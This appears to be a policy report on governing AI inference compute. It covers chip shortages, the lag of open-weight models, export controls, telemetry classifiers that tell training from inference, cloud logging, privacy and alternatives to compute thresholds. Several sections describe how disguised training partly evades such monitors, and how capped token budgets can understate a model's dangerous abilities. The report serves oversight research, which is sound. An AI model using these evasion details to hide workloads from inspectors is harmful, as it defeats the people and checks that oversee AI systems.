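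A shortage of chips could slow the decline. Epoch AI estimates that the world's demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them is growing 3.4-fold. Demand was between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second in early 2026. Nvidia's newest racks, which make up about 40 percent of the world's computing power, could supply 20 billion tokens per second for short requests but only 500 million for the long contexts that agents use. Epoch AI reports that chip rental prices rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026. If the shortage gets worse, it expects the best models to go to those who can pay, while everyone else moves to smaller ones. Companies that already own or have reserved large fleets of chips would gain the most.

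### Open weights on other people's chips

Anyone with enough chips can run an open-weight model, so a developer can keep an ability to itself only until open models catch up. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that open models have trailed closed ones by about four months on average since January 2026, as measured by Epoch's own capabilities index, a gap similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

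Other measurements give a longer lag. *How far behind are open models?* compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. The private tests are probably the better guide, since developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. The gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* shows a similar pattern on the Arena Leaderboard, where the best closed model led the best open one by 0.5 percent in August 2024 and 3.3 percent in March 2026.

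The lead can shrink suddenly. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, Artificial Analysis scored it 55, which Willison reports was behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Moonshot published the weights in November, and the leading American companies released newer models the same month.

Open weights are especially useful to a developer that is short of chips. Scientific American points out that publishing Kimi K3 could spread the model far beyond Moonshot's own computing infrastructure. Cloud companies around the world can buy the chips and serve the customers. If the model needed 100 times the usual inference to compete, those customers would have to pay for all of it. Ord expects that this would make open models less useful and less worrying, except, again, for someone with only a few important tasks.

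The strongest open models are becoming too large for most people to run themselves, since few people own the hardware they need, such as eight GB200s. Smaller models are an alternative. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models for a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier on several general tests. Such a card is slow, but its owner can leave it running for weeks. Customer checks by cloud companies cannot catch this use because it doesn't involve the cloud.

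### Export controls on inference chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Its 2023 rules set limits based mainly on arithmetic speed, which matters most for training. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market to stay below those limits. The H20 has about a seventh of the H100's arithmetic speed, but it has more memory, 96 gigabytes against 80, and can read it faster. A chip generating tokens spends much of its time waiting for memory, so the H20 is good for inference despite being weak for training. The rules missed much of the chip's value for inference, much as a threshold on training compute misses the compute used for inference.

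In April 2025, the US government began to require a licence for exporting Nvidia's H20 chip to China. It told Nvidia that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, but the requirement also kept inference capacity from Chinese companies. The government reversed its position in July and agreed in August to grant licences in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, which is much better than the H20 at both training and inference. The Commerce Department moved such sales to case-by-case review in January 2026.

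In September 2026, Epoch AI concluded that other controls still limited Huawei's most important ways of scaling up its AI hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Chinese developers are therefore much closer to the frontier in model quality than in the number of chips they can run their models on.

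If performance depends increasingly on inference, that shortage will matter more. A Chinese company with an excellent model might have to run fewer copies of it than an American rival, or give each task less compute. Ord is right that dispersal makes export controls easier to evade, but the controls can still limit how much work a country can do with AI.

Export controls do little to stop small-scale use. Trade data suggest that smugglers moved about $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia, according to Stewart. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be 100,000 chips. If they are scattered among many buyers, nobody could easily assemble them for a frontier training run, but a few dozen linked together could run Kimi K3.

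## Is inference compute harder to monitor?

A frontier training run has one owner, occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, and uses a total amount of compute that a regulator can compare with a threshold. Inference is a continuous stream of small jobs for millions of people, and most of these jobs are harmless and many are private. The company that serves a model can easily count this compute, since it usually charges by the token. Outsiders have a much harder time finding out what the tokens were for, and if someone runs a downloaded model on their own chips, there may be no record of it that anyone else holds.

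### What a regulator would need to see

To enforce a training threshold, a regulator needs to know who is training a model and how many operations the run takes, but does not need to see the training text.

Total inference compute is much less informative. A data centre that generates 100 million tokens may have given 100,000 people answers of 1,000 tokens each, or it may have run one agent through a long attack on a network. To tell these apart, a regulator would have to know how much compute went into each task, which means linking the hundreds of requests that an agent makes. Heavy use isn't suspicious in itself, because an agent rewriting a company's software can use as many tokens as one breaking into a network. To distinguish those two, someone would eventually have to look at the text or at what the agent did.

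Confirming that a data centre is doing only inference is a narrower problem, and most experiments so far address it. MIRI's proposed treaty depends on solving it, because the treaty would restrict training and allow inference.

### Telling training from inference

Training, unlike inference, regularly updates the model's weights. Each update mostly moves data in and out of memory and needs little arithmetic, so a chip's power draw dips during the update.

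Cloud companies can look for these differences in data they already collect, such as chip-hours, power draw and network traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites classifiers that identified AI training from such data with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs.

Readings from the chips can also help reveal training. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips provide once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. They collected 1,404 runs on nine chip models, and their classifier told training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. It missed 1.1 percent of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.1 percent of everything else. At those rates, if a data centre mostly did inference and only one job in a hundred was training, about three alarms in four would be false. The classifier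 did worse when the researchers disguised the training, and in the hardest case it caught only 43 percent.

An inspector may prefer a sensor that doesn't rely on the operator's software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open-weight models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. They also tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. An improved classifier caught three of them at least 99 percent of the time. It caught the fourth 48 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the model, and an extra rule raised that to at least 98 percent.

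A monitor can also learn to recognize permitted work and flag everything else. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. An inspector might be able to ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run should set off thousands at once, but nobody has shown that this works at scale.

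Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters, about one six-thousandth the size of a trillion-parameter model. The method also depends on good recordings of the permitted work. When Kimpson left out recordings of the chip at rest, the monitor sounded the alarm almost constantly while the chip was idle. An inspector would notice that, but some other faults in the recordings don't cause such false alarms.

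*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared et al., 2026) looks for signals that an inspector could use without trusting the chip's own software. It finds that delays in computation and memory access can reveal patterns of use, and it presents these signals as a complement to other checks.

### Why reinforcement learning blurs the line

Reinforcement learning mixes inference, in which the model generates attempts at a task, with weight updates. If the inference takes two-thirds of the chip time, a monitor will see inference for most of the run. A developer may also run the two on different chips for ordinary engineering reasons. A monitor could then correctly identify some chips as doing only inference, even though they are part of a training run.

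In reinforcement learning, the chips that generate attempts must keep receiving updated weights, whereas a model that serves customers can keep the same weights for weeks. An inspector could use this difference to tell the two systems apart, but would need information about traffic between chips or access to the developer's logs. None of the three classification experiments lists reinforcement learning among its ordinary training workloads, so their high accuracy may not carry over to it.

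The EU's threshold is harder to check when models generate text that is used in training. The total should include the compute used to generate that text, but not the compute used to generate the same text for a customer. The chips may perform identical operations in both cases, so only the developer's records of how the text was used would show the difference.

### Two reviews of the available tools

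Samar Ansari of the University of Chester published two reviews in 2026, each rating how ready 20 monitoring and control mechanisms are. *Hardware-Level Governance*, from April, covers chips, data centres and cloud companies. *Beyond Training*, from September, covers requests to a running model. Both reviews sort the mechanisms into monitoring, which produces evidence about what a system is doing; verification, which checks that evidence; and enforcement, which limits what the system can do. The table gives examples at each level of readiness.

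| Rating | Hardware review | Inference review |
|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records, rough power monitoring, physical inspections, export controls | Token counts, account identity, rate limits, output filters |
| Near-term | Customer checks, chip registries, software that locates chips | Secure hardware that confirms which model ran |
| Needs research | Counting operations on the chip, proof of how a model was trained | Cryptographic proof of inference, a certificate for each answer |
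| Speculative | Training that needs several parties' cryptographic approval | Energy monitoring for each request |

The hardware review lists eight mechanisms as usable now, some only in a basic form, while the inference review lists 15. The counts differ partly because the reviews measure different things. The inference review counts a mechanism as "currently deployable" if at least one major provider already runs the underlying technology commercially. The provider may have built it for billing or security, and it may not be good enough for a regulator.

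Neither review tested the mechanisms. The hardware ratings come from published research, and Ansari took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. Ansari also noted that nobody had systematically tested workload classification against deliberate disguise, which Rahman and Tajdari did two months later. The inference ratings rest largely on product documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and, in less detail, Amazon. A second person independently rated seven of the 20 inference mechanisms, agreed on five, and rated the other two one step more cautiously.

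*Beyond Training* also rates how well the 20 mechanisms would work against different opponents. It judges 13 adequate against a user with few resources, but only three against one with a state's resources. If the state runs the model itself, it judges none adequate and 17 inadequate, mostly because they need the system operator's cooperation. These are one researcher's judgements, but the pattern is plausible, since an organisation that sets its own rate limit can also remove it.

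### Closed models already pass through a meter

For closed models, inference can be easier to observe than training. Developers train these models internally, so outsiders usually have only the developer's own report of the compute used. Requests from paying customers generate bills and logs tied to customer accounts.

*Beyond Training* documents what four providers can already record about inference. All four count the tokens in each request and can report reasoning tokens separately for models that use them. These records cover the compute that training thresholds leave out. The providers also identify each customer's account, and most can show which region handled a request. OpenAI normally keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days, though it lets some customers keep their content out of them. Google's standard period is 90 days.

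Sometimes a company other than the developer also has records of a model's use. Google sells access to Anthropic's Claude models through its cloud service, and for the most capable ones it keeps logs of requests and answers for 60 days, regardless of Anthropic's own retention policy. A regulator could in principle use such logs to check a developer's figures.

Inference that the leading companies sell to customers can probably be monitored. A developer's own use of its models is harder to monitor because it involves no customer and no outside bill. If 1,000 agents spend a week improving the next model, the developer may have excellent records, but a regulator would have to ask for them and trust that they were complete.

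### Checks on customers who rent chips

Cloud companies can also check customers who rent chips instead of buying access to a model. *Hardware-Level Governance* describes "know-your-customer" proposals under which a provider would establish who a customer is, who owns the business and what the computing is for. The provider could also add up a customer's chip-hours, without seeing any code or data, and raise a warning when the total reached some fraction of a training threshold. The review rates these checks as near-term because each provider sees only the computing it supplies, so providers would have to share information to see a customer's total use.

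A running total suits training better than inference, because the law sets no threshold for inference. A new US rule avoids this problem by counting the computing capacity a customer can use, whatever the customer does with it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that since 19 November, suppliers have needed a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule is meant to stop companies from evading export controls by renting chips in other countries, according to BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued it.

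The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. That comes to about 750 Nvidia H100s, or four of the newer GB200 racks. At 300 agents per rack, a customer could run about 1,250 agents before the data centre reached the limit. The rule adds up capacity across linked data centres and applies to both training and inference.

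The rule requires companies to find out who their customers' parent companies are, but not what the customers are computing. It is also too new for anyone to know how well it works.

### Checking a company's account of its inference

A regulator can check a company's logs by rerunning a sample of the logged requests on a trusted machine and comparing the answers. Even when the logs are accurate, the answers can differ slightly, because models pick tokens partly at random and computers round numbers in different ways. *DiFR* (2025) handles the randomness by using the same random seed, the number that determines the random choices, for both runs. In tests, the method distinguished a model from a version compressed to 4-bit numbers almost perfectly within 300 tokens.

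*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar comparison to look for stolen weights hidden in a model's answers, and tests it on open-weight models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. Such methods can show that an answer came from the declared model, but not whether the person who asked for it was planning a crime.

Rival governments would also have to agree on a machine to trust. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this "a tall order". They suggest physically restricting the connections between chips, which requires less knowledge of the work the chips are doing. An operator could have groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Text would fit through the slow connections, but the corrections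 that chips exchange in a large training run would not. *Hardware-Level Governance* rates chips with such built-in limits as speculative, and notes that developers are learning to train with much less communication.

A recording device at the edge of the data centre could supply the sample to check. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes one that captures all traffic in and out of a site serving a language model, so that a separate cluster can later replay the declared work. The device would not directly reveal undeclared work whose results never left the building.

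In theory, a company could attach a cryptographic proof to each answer showing that a particular model produced it, without revealing the weights or requiring anyone to run the model again. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) reports that the most efficient earlier system took 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as a normal server takes to read the prompt. That system's proofs also apply to a simplified version of the model, which uses whole numbers and can give different answers from the version customers use.

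Secure hardware is closer to practical use. A protected area of the chip can sign a statement about which model ran, although the regulator must then trust the chip's manufacturer. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance* said the technique needed more research for AI chips, partly because existing systems didn't support work spread across several chips. *Beyond Training* says it is near-term for inference and that providers could already build it into their services.

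### Open models on private chips

Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, which can keep the same records as the developer of a closed model. Others run the models themselves. The table shows what people other than the user can normally find out.

| Where the model runs | Who else has records | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Through a developer's or host's service | The company providing the service | Account, tokens and, for a limited time, often the text |
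| On rented chips | The cloud company | Customer, chip-hours, power and network use |
| On the user's own chips | Perhaps the chip seller and the electricity supplier | Purchases and total power use |

Governments can find some large undeclared data centres through satellite and infrared images, inspections and information from suppliers of specialised equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses these methods and expects some well-hidden sites to escape them. A frontier training run needs a large site for a long time, which gives inspectors something to look for, but someone using inference to solve one difficult problem doesn't need such a site.

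*Beyond Training* concludes that hardware is the only place left to apply rules to models running entirely outside commercial services. H100 chips already have counters for operations and memory use, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, not to resist tampering. *Hardware-Level Governance* cites an estimate that secure meters would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. If work began now, they would be widespread some time between 2032 and 2034, and many older chips would still have no meter. Even a perfect meter would only count operations, not show what the owner was using them for.

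### The cost to privacy

Monitoring inference raises more privacy problems than monitoring training. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier for training, for example, works without access to the model's weights or training data. Inference records concern people who may be asking about an illness, a divorce or an employer's secrets. *Beyond Training* argues that monitoring individual requests is closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting. It finds that whether privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR would permit monitoring detailed enough to enforce rules is unsettled. A request may also come from one country, go to a company based in another and run on chips in a third, giving several governments a claim to regulate it.

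Counting a user's tokens intrudes on their privacy much less than reading their text, but it can't distinguish an attacker from a busy programmer. Reading the text would help, but it would greatly reduce everyone else's privacy and could put many innocent users under suspicion. Suppose one user in a million is planning an attack, and a filter catches every attacker but wrongly flags one innocent user in a thousand. It would flag about 1,000 innocent people for every attacker.

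A regulator could learn a good deal from companies' token totals for their heaviest users without seeing anyone's conversations. The case for routine access to those conversations is much weaker, especially since providers already filter requests for abuse. For open models on private machines, even counting tokens would require software or hardware that reports on what people do with their own computers.

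## What could repair or replace the thresholds?

Changing a threshold to flag fewer harmless models often means missing more of the dangerous ones, and vice versa. People who want the EU's rules to cover fewer companies favour a higher threshold, while those who worry about inference want rules that also reach models trained with less compute. The main proposals are to adjust the threshold, add a lower tier for reasoning models, test capabilities directly, regulate the company instead of the model, or place duties on whoever runs models at large scale.

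### Adjusting the number

Providers can follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The independent experts who led the drafting of its systemic-risk rules assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to them. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they warned that the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold might soon cover far more than the most advanced models. They asked the Commission to consider updating the threshold, giving providers a fast way to contest the presumption, and adding criteria based on capability.

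By Epoch AI's estimates, raising the EU's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP would exempt GPT-4 and GPT-4o from the presumption of systemic risk. The Commission would have fewer outdated models to review, but it would also miss any dangerous model trained with an amount of compute between the two thresholds. Models trained with less compute that become more capable through inference would remain outside the rules.

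A threshold could also move with the frontier, for instance by covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run so far. Kumar and Manning expect that to keep the number of newly covered models fairly steady. If Grok 4 were still the largest run, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But developers no longer disclose their largest runs, so a company couldn't know whether its next model would be covered unless a regulator collected the figures and published the threshold. The threshold could also only rise, so a larger run by one company could exempt another company's model without making that model any less able to attack a hospital.

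Another option is to count post-training more heavily, since it has recently added more capability per operation than pre-training. The joint post by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind's newsletter calls for research into better compute measures but doesn't propose a weight, and one would be hard to choose. If reinforcement learning takes a tenth as much compute as pre-training and makes a model as good as one pre-trained with ten times the compute, each operation of reinforcement learning is worth 90 of pre-training, because 1 + 0.1 × 90 = 10. With that weight, the total for Grok 4, which apparently used equal amounts of both, would be 91 times its pre-training compute. Nothing about its performance suggests a jump that large. The weight would have to fall as the amount of reinforcement learning grew, and would also depend on how good the base model and the reward model were.

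### A lower tier for reasoning models

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord suggested keeping the 10²⁶ threshold and adding a second one, at perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training, for models whose post-training lets them use a lot of inference. This would address the models that the present thresholds miss. Ord repeated the idea in October 2025, but he thinks it would make the rules more complex and lose the clear line that makes the current ones workable.

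The definition may also no longer exclude many models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) observes that almost every other frontier developer copied o1's approach within months. If nearly all new general-purpose models can reason at length, a special tier for reasoning models amounts to lowering the threshold tenfold in the EU and a hundredfold in California. By Epoch AI's 2025 counts, that would bring in between 33 and 324 models. Such a tier seems practical only if its duties are light, such as notifying the regulator and running one set of tests.

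MIRI's proposed treaty instead sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which specify thresholds, and MIRI's is the only one with a numerical cap on post-training. The other three would ban training above 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ FLOP. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero probably took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, so MIRI's cap would have stopped it early. The cap would also have prevented every harmless use of that model, which MIRI accepts because it wants to halt progress towards superintelligence. A government that only wants to know which models to examine has no reason to accept that loss.

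### Testing what a model can do

A regulator could also decide which models to cover by measuring their capabilities. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado wants Congress to have CAISI define frontier models by the abilities that matter for catastrophic risk, and update the definition regularly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI to include any general-purpose model or system that performs no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of tests. Open-weight models that trail the leaders by a few months would qualify, whatever their training compute. Ord notes that the EU could adopt capability-based criteria under the existing AI Act, but California could not under SB 53.

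All of these rules depend on how evaluators run the tests, and especially on when they stop them. On cyber and software tasks, AISI found that an agent uses thousands of tokens for work that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work, and billions for a week's work. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. For example, suppose a test has ten one-hour tasks and ten ten-hour tasks, and an agent needs a million tokens for each hour of human work. The agent would score 50 percent with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task and 100 percent with a limit of 10 million. An evaluator who saw only the lower score might conclude that the agent couldn't do ten-hour tasks, when it had run out of tokens.

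McFadyen and colleagues point out that when a model's score stops rising with more tokens, the model may have reached its limit, or the test may give it no way to use the extra tokens. For example, an agent can't recover from a wrong submission if the test allows only one. They recommend that evaluators publish scores across a range of token budgets, along with the rules of the test.

Small token budgets are still useful for ranking models. AISI kept a limit of 2.5 million tokens for some of its comparisons because, without it, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate how long a task they can handle. AISI acknowledges that the limit "artificially lowers success rates", which makes it a bad way to decide whether a model is safe.

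To find a sufficient budget, AISI is developing what it calls "minimum informative budgets", which it would check by raising the limit until a model stops reaching harder tasks. Its partner Irregular has proposed tracking the cost per success, meaning the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Here is an invented example with 100 attempts at each budget:

| Cost per attempt | Successes | Cost per success |
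|---|---|---|
| $1 | 2 | $50 |
| $5 | 25 | $20 |
| $20 | 30 | $67 |

AISI and Irregular found the same pattern on difficult tasks, with the cost per success falling and then rising as the budget grew. They suggest setting the budget where that cost is lowest, to avoid wasting money. A regulator should probably test with larger budgets too, because an attacker who needs only one break-in may be willing to pay $67.

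The computing for such tests is cheap compared with training. AISI's analysis of task length used 78 of its cyber tasks. Ten attempts at each would cost $7,800 at $10 per attempt, the average AISI paid for runs of up to 50 million tokens. Evaluators also need new tasks long enough to use a large budget, and people who can tell a real failure from a software fault.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's more basic objection is that developers have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brings them under regulation. The public would then lose information it now gets only because companies volunteer it. A law can reduce this problem by requiring the tests regardless of what the developer expects to find, but it then needs another criterion, such as training compute or company size, to decide who must run them.

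### The Code of Practice and repeat tests

Providers that sign the Code's rules on systemic risk have already agreed to take inference into account. They must test their models in ways that minimise the risk of underestimating what the models can do, and the Code lists adjusting inference compute as one way to do this. The tests must at least match what the relevant attackers could get out of the model, as well as the tools and software that ordinary users are likely to have. Evaluators must have enough compute for long runs, parallel runs and repeats.

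The Code sets no token budget, and its closest equivalent is the requirement to match attackers. A criminal can easily afford a $10 attempt with 50 million tokens, so a provider would struggle to justify a cyber test that stopped at 2.5 million. Anthropic's attack on HAWK cost $100,000, which a state could afford, so tests aimed at state attackers would need a far larger budget.

Signatories must also test again as circumstances change. Each must write a safety framework that names and justifies the points at which it will run lighter tests. The Code suggests defining these points by time, training compute, inference compute or the number of people with access. If a model's abilities change materially, for instance because of an "increase in inference compute", the provider must update its risk report to the EU's AI Office. If the provider causes the change itself, it must finish the update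 and a full risk assessment before releasing the change. A new product setting that lets an old model work ten times as long could therefore require a fresh assessment, even though the model's training compute would be the same. Providers must also update the report on their most capable models every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or another exception applies.

The Code leaves developers to decide exactly when to repeat tests. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, has written a sample framework for a hypothetical developer, with specific points for lighter and full tests during development and deployment. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) compares eight developers' tests with the Code. It describes cyber tests with flexible token limits, and tests on chemical and biological weapons that counted success within five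 attempts. Both practices improve a single round of testing, but neither commits a developer to another round when users start spending more on inference.

A company that chooses its own conditions for testing can also change them. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) says all three leading developers have, within the past two years, weakened or sidestepped their safety promises. ARI is campaigning for an enforceable federal standard, so it has an interest in presenting the record this way. The EU can at least enforce the AI Act against a provider of a systemic-risk model if it neglects its legal duties, whether or not it has signed the Code.

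### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply frontier AI rules to large developers instead of to individual models. In their sample text, a developer is covered if it spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. Its duties would cover all its risky activities, including how it guards research secrets and uses unreleased models. The proposal leaves open how strict those duties would be. They could range from public disclosure to constant inspection like that of nuclear plants.

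A regulator that looks only at how much a company spends would avoid many disputes about counting operations. It would not have to decide whether repeated operations count twice when a training run crashes and restarts from an earlier point, or whether all of a model's inference is also training if the model keeps learning while people use it. It also would not have to decide whether a model above the threshold passes on its status when it discovers a design that lets its successor be trained with little compute. Nor would it matter whether a new ability came from training, longer answers or hundreds of small models working together. The company would have to report important new capabilities at regular intervals, whatever combination of models it found them in.

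State laws in California, New York and Illinois all reserve their strictest duties for companies with revenue of about $500 million or more, but each law still requires a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Maldonado, New York adopted California's language in March 2026, removing a $100 million minimum for compute costs and a clause on distilled models. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, has the same definition. A company with $10 billion in revenue would escape if its best model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train, however much inference it used. A test based on research spending would probably cover that company, as well as a start-up that spends billions before it has much revenue.

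Companies might try to split their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long experience with this tactic in banking and labour law, and that so few companies are at the frontier that an attempt would be obvious. They give more weight to the objection that dangerous abilities could spread to models well behind the frontier, made by companies too small to be covered. They write that "we do not have any very good answer" for those models, but they suggest strengthening critical infrastructure, partly with the help of frontier models.

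Ord thinks that secret progress inside companies may strengthen the case for this approach, and the joint Epoch AI and Google DeepMind post lists it as an option. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that the US executive branch is considering a self-regulatory body whose rules would be legally binding on all frontier developers. Critics fear that the industry would control such a body or that the body's rules would stifle development. The article argues that careful design and a supervising agency could limit both risks.

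### Duties on large-scale deployment

Rules could also apply when someone runs a model. Adding inference compute to the training total would achieve little, because generating even 500 million tokens with a model that has 40 billion active parameters would add compute equal to only 0.0004 percent of the EU's threshold.

Most proposals focus on the companies that supply the computing. *Beyond Training* discusses extending customer checks from people who rent chips to people who send requests to a model. Providers could keep records, verify what customers tell them and cut off those who break the rules. These controls apply to a model of any size. They can also keep working after a user tries to train away the model's built-in safeguards, because they are outside the model. Caputo (2025) considers having cloud companies report very large spending on inference, but sees the approach as intrusive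 and uncertain. For applications that are already regulated, Caparelli Piochi proposes keeping logs of the model's reasoning.

It is difficult to choose a level that would catch an attacker without flagging ordinary businesses. Fifty programmers who each use 10 million tokens a day would use 500 million in total. An attacker could spread the same amount across several accounts, which the provider would then have to link.

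Two of the treaty proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* also set limits on computing speed. One regulates activity above 10¹⁷ operations per second and the other above 10¹⁸. A single rack of 72 GB200 chips can exceed the lower limit. If that limit applied to every use of the chips, it would cover some fairly small operators but also put a great many ordinary data centres under supervision.

Ball and Ramakrishnan oppose relying on rules about use because they think such rules can burden far more people than rules about developers. Their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill on AI decisions about jobs, loans and other services. They argue that a small business might have had to write a risk plan and an impact assessment merely for advertising a job on social media. Duties limited to large hosting companies would avoid much of that burden, but they would miss people who run models on their own chips.

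### One open model under each proposal

Suppose a start-up trains an open-weight reasoning model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of it in post-training. The company has annual revenue of $100 million and spends $300 million on research. The model is mediocre at hacking with 2.5 million tokens per task, but matches the best closed models with 500 million. At the price AISI estimated for GLM-5.2, that many tokens would cost about $230. No model is known to fit this description, and GLM-5.2 itself stalled partway through AISI's simulated network with 100 million tokens. But the case is worth planning for, because AISI saw no plateau in performance when it tested the best closed models on such networks.

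| Proposal | Would it cover the model? | When? | Who would bear the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the threshold or tie it to the largest run | No | Never | Victims of any attack |
| Weight post-training | Only with a weight of 6 or more, for the EU's threshold | Before training | Every developer that uses a lot of reinforcement learning |
| Add a tier at 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes | Before training | The start-up and makers of other small reasoning models |
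| Cap post-training at 10²³ FLOP | Yes, by banning it | During post-training | The start-up and everyone who would have used the model |
| Test with a large token budget | Yes, if someone runs the test | After training | The developer or a public testing body |
| Regulate large companies | No | Never | Large companies, for their other work |
| Place duties on deployment | Only on hosted services and rented chips | After release | Hosts, cloud companies and their customers |

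The company-based rule depends entirely on who trained the model. If Meta had released the same weights, the $1 billion test would have covered Meta. The state laws would still not have covered the model, because its training compute is a twentieth of their threshold.

Timing matters especially for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded. The Commission could designate the model as a systemic risk after seeing evidence of what it can do. But the start-up's model is below 10²⁵ FLOP, so the start-up has no duty to produce that evidence, and a public body might not test the model until after its release. A capability test would therefore help most if a lower compute tier made it compulsory before release.

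That combination would not be very expensive for this start-up. Ten attempts at each of 78 tasks, with 500 million tokens per attempt, would cost about $180,000. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, the chips for the training run would cost about $3.5 million, so the test would add about 5 percent. Evaluators could save money by starting with small budgets and continuing only if the scores were still rising. Caputo raises the possibility of subsidising evaluations for small developers, which would move some of the cost to taxpayers. Developers of harmless models above 10²⁴ FLOP would have to run the same tests and would bear most of the cost of false alarms.

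The lower tier would also have to cover companies that modify other people's models. Suppose one company publishes the base model, trained with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and another adds the 10²⁴ FLOP of post-training. The second company's compute is a quarter of the original training compute, below the one-third threshold the Commission uses to identify a new provider. It could release the dangerous version without taking on a provider's duties, unless the Commission decided that the change in capability was significant anyway.

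If the test found the danger in time, the start-up could keep the weights private and offer the model through its own service, where it could limit token budgets and watch for attacks. The Code already lists initially withholding the weights as a possible safety measure. Users would be unable to run the model privately, and the start-up would have to pay for the chips to serve them.
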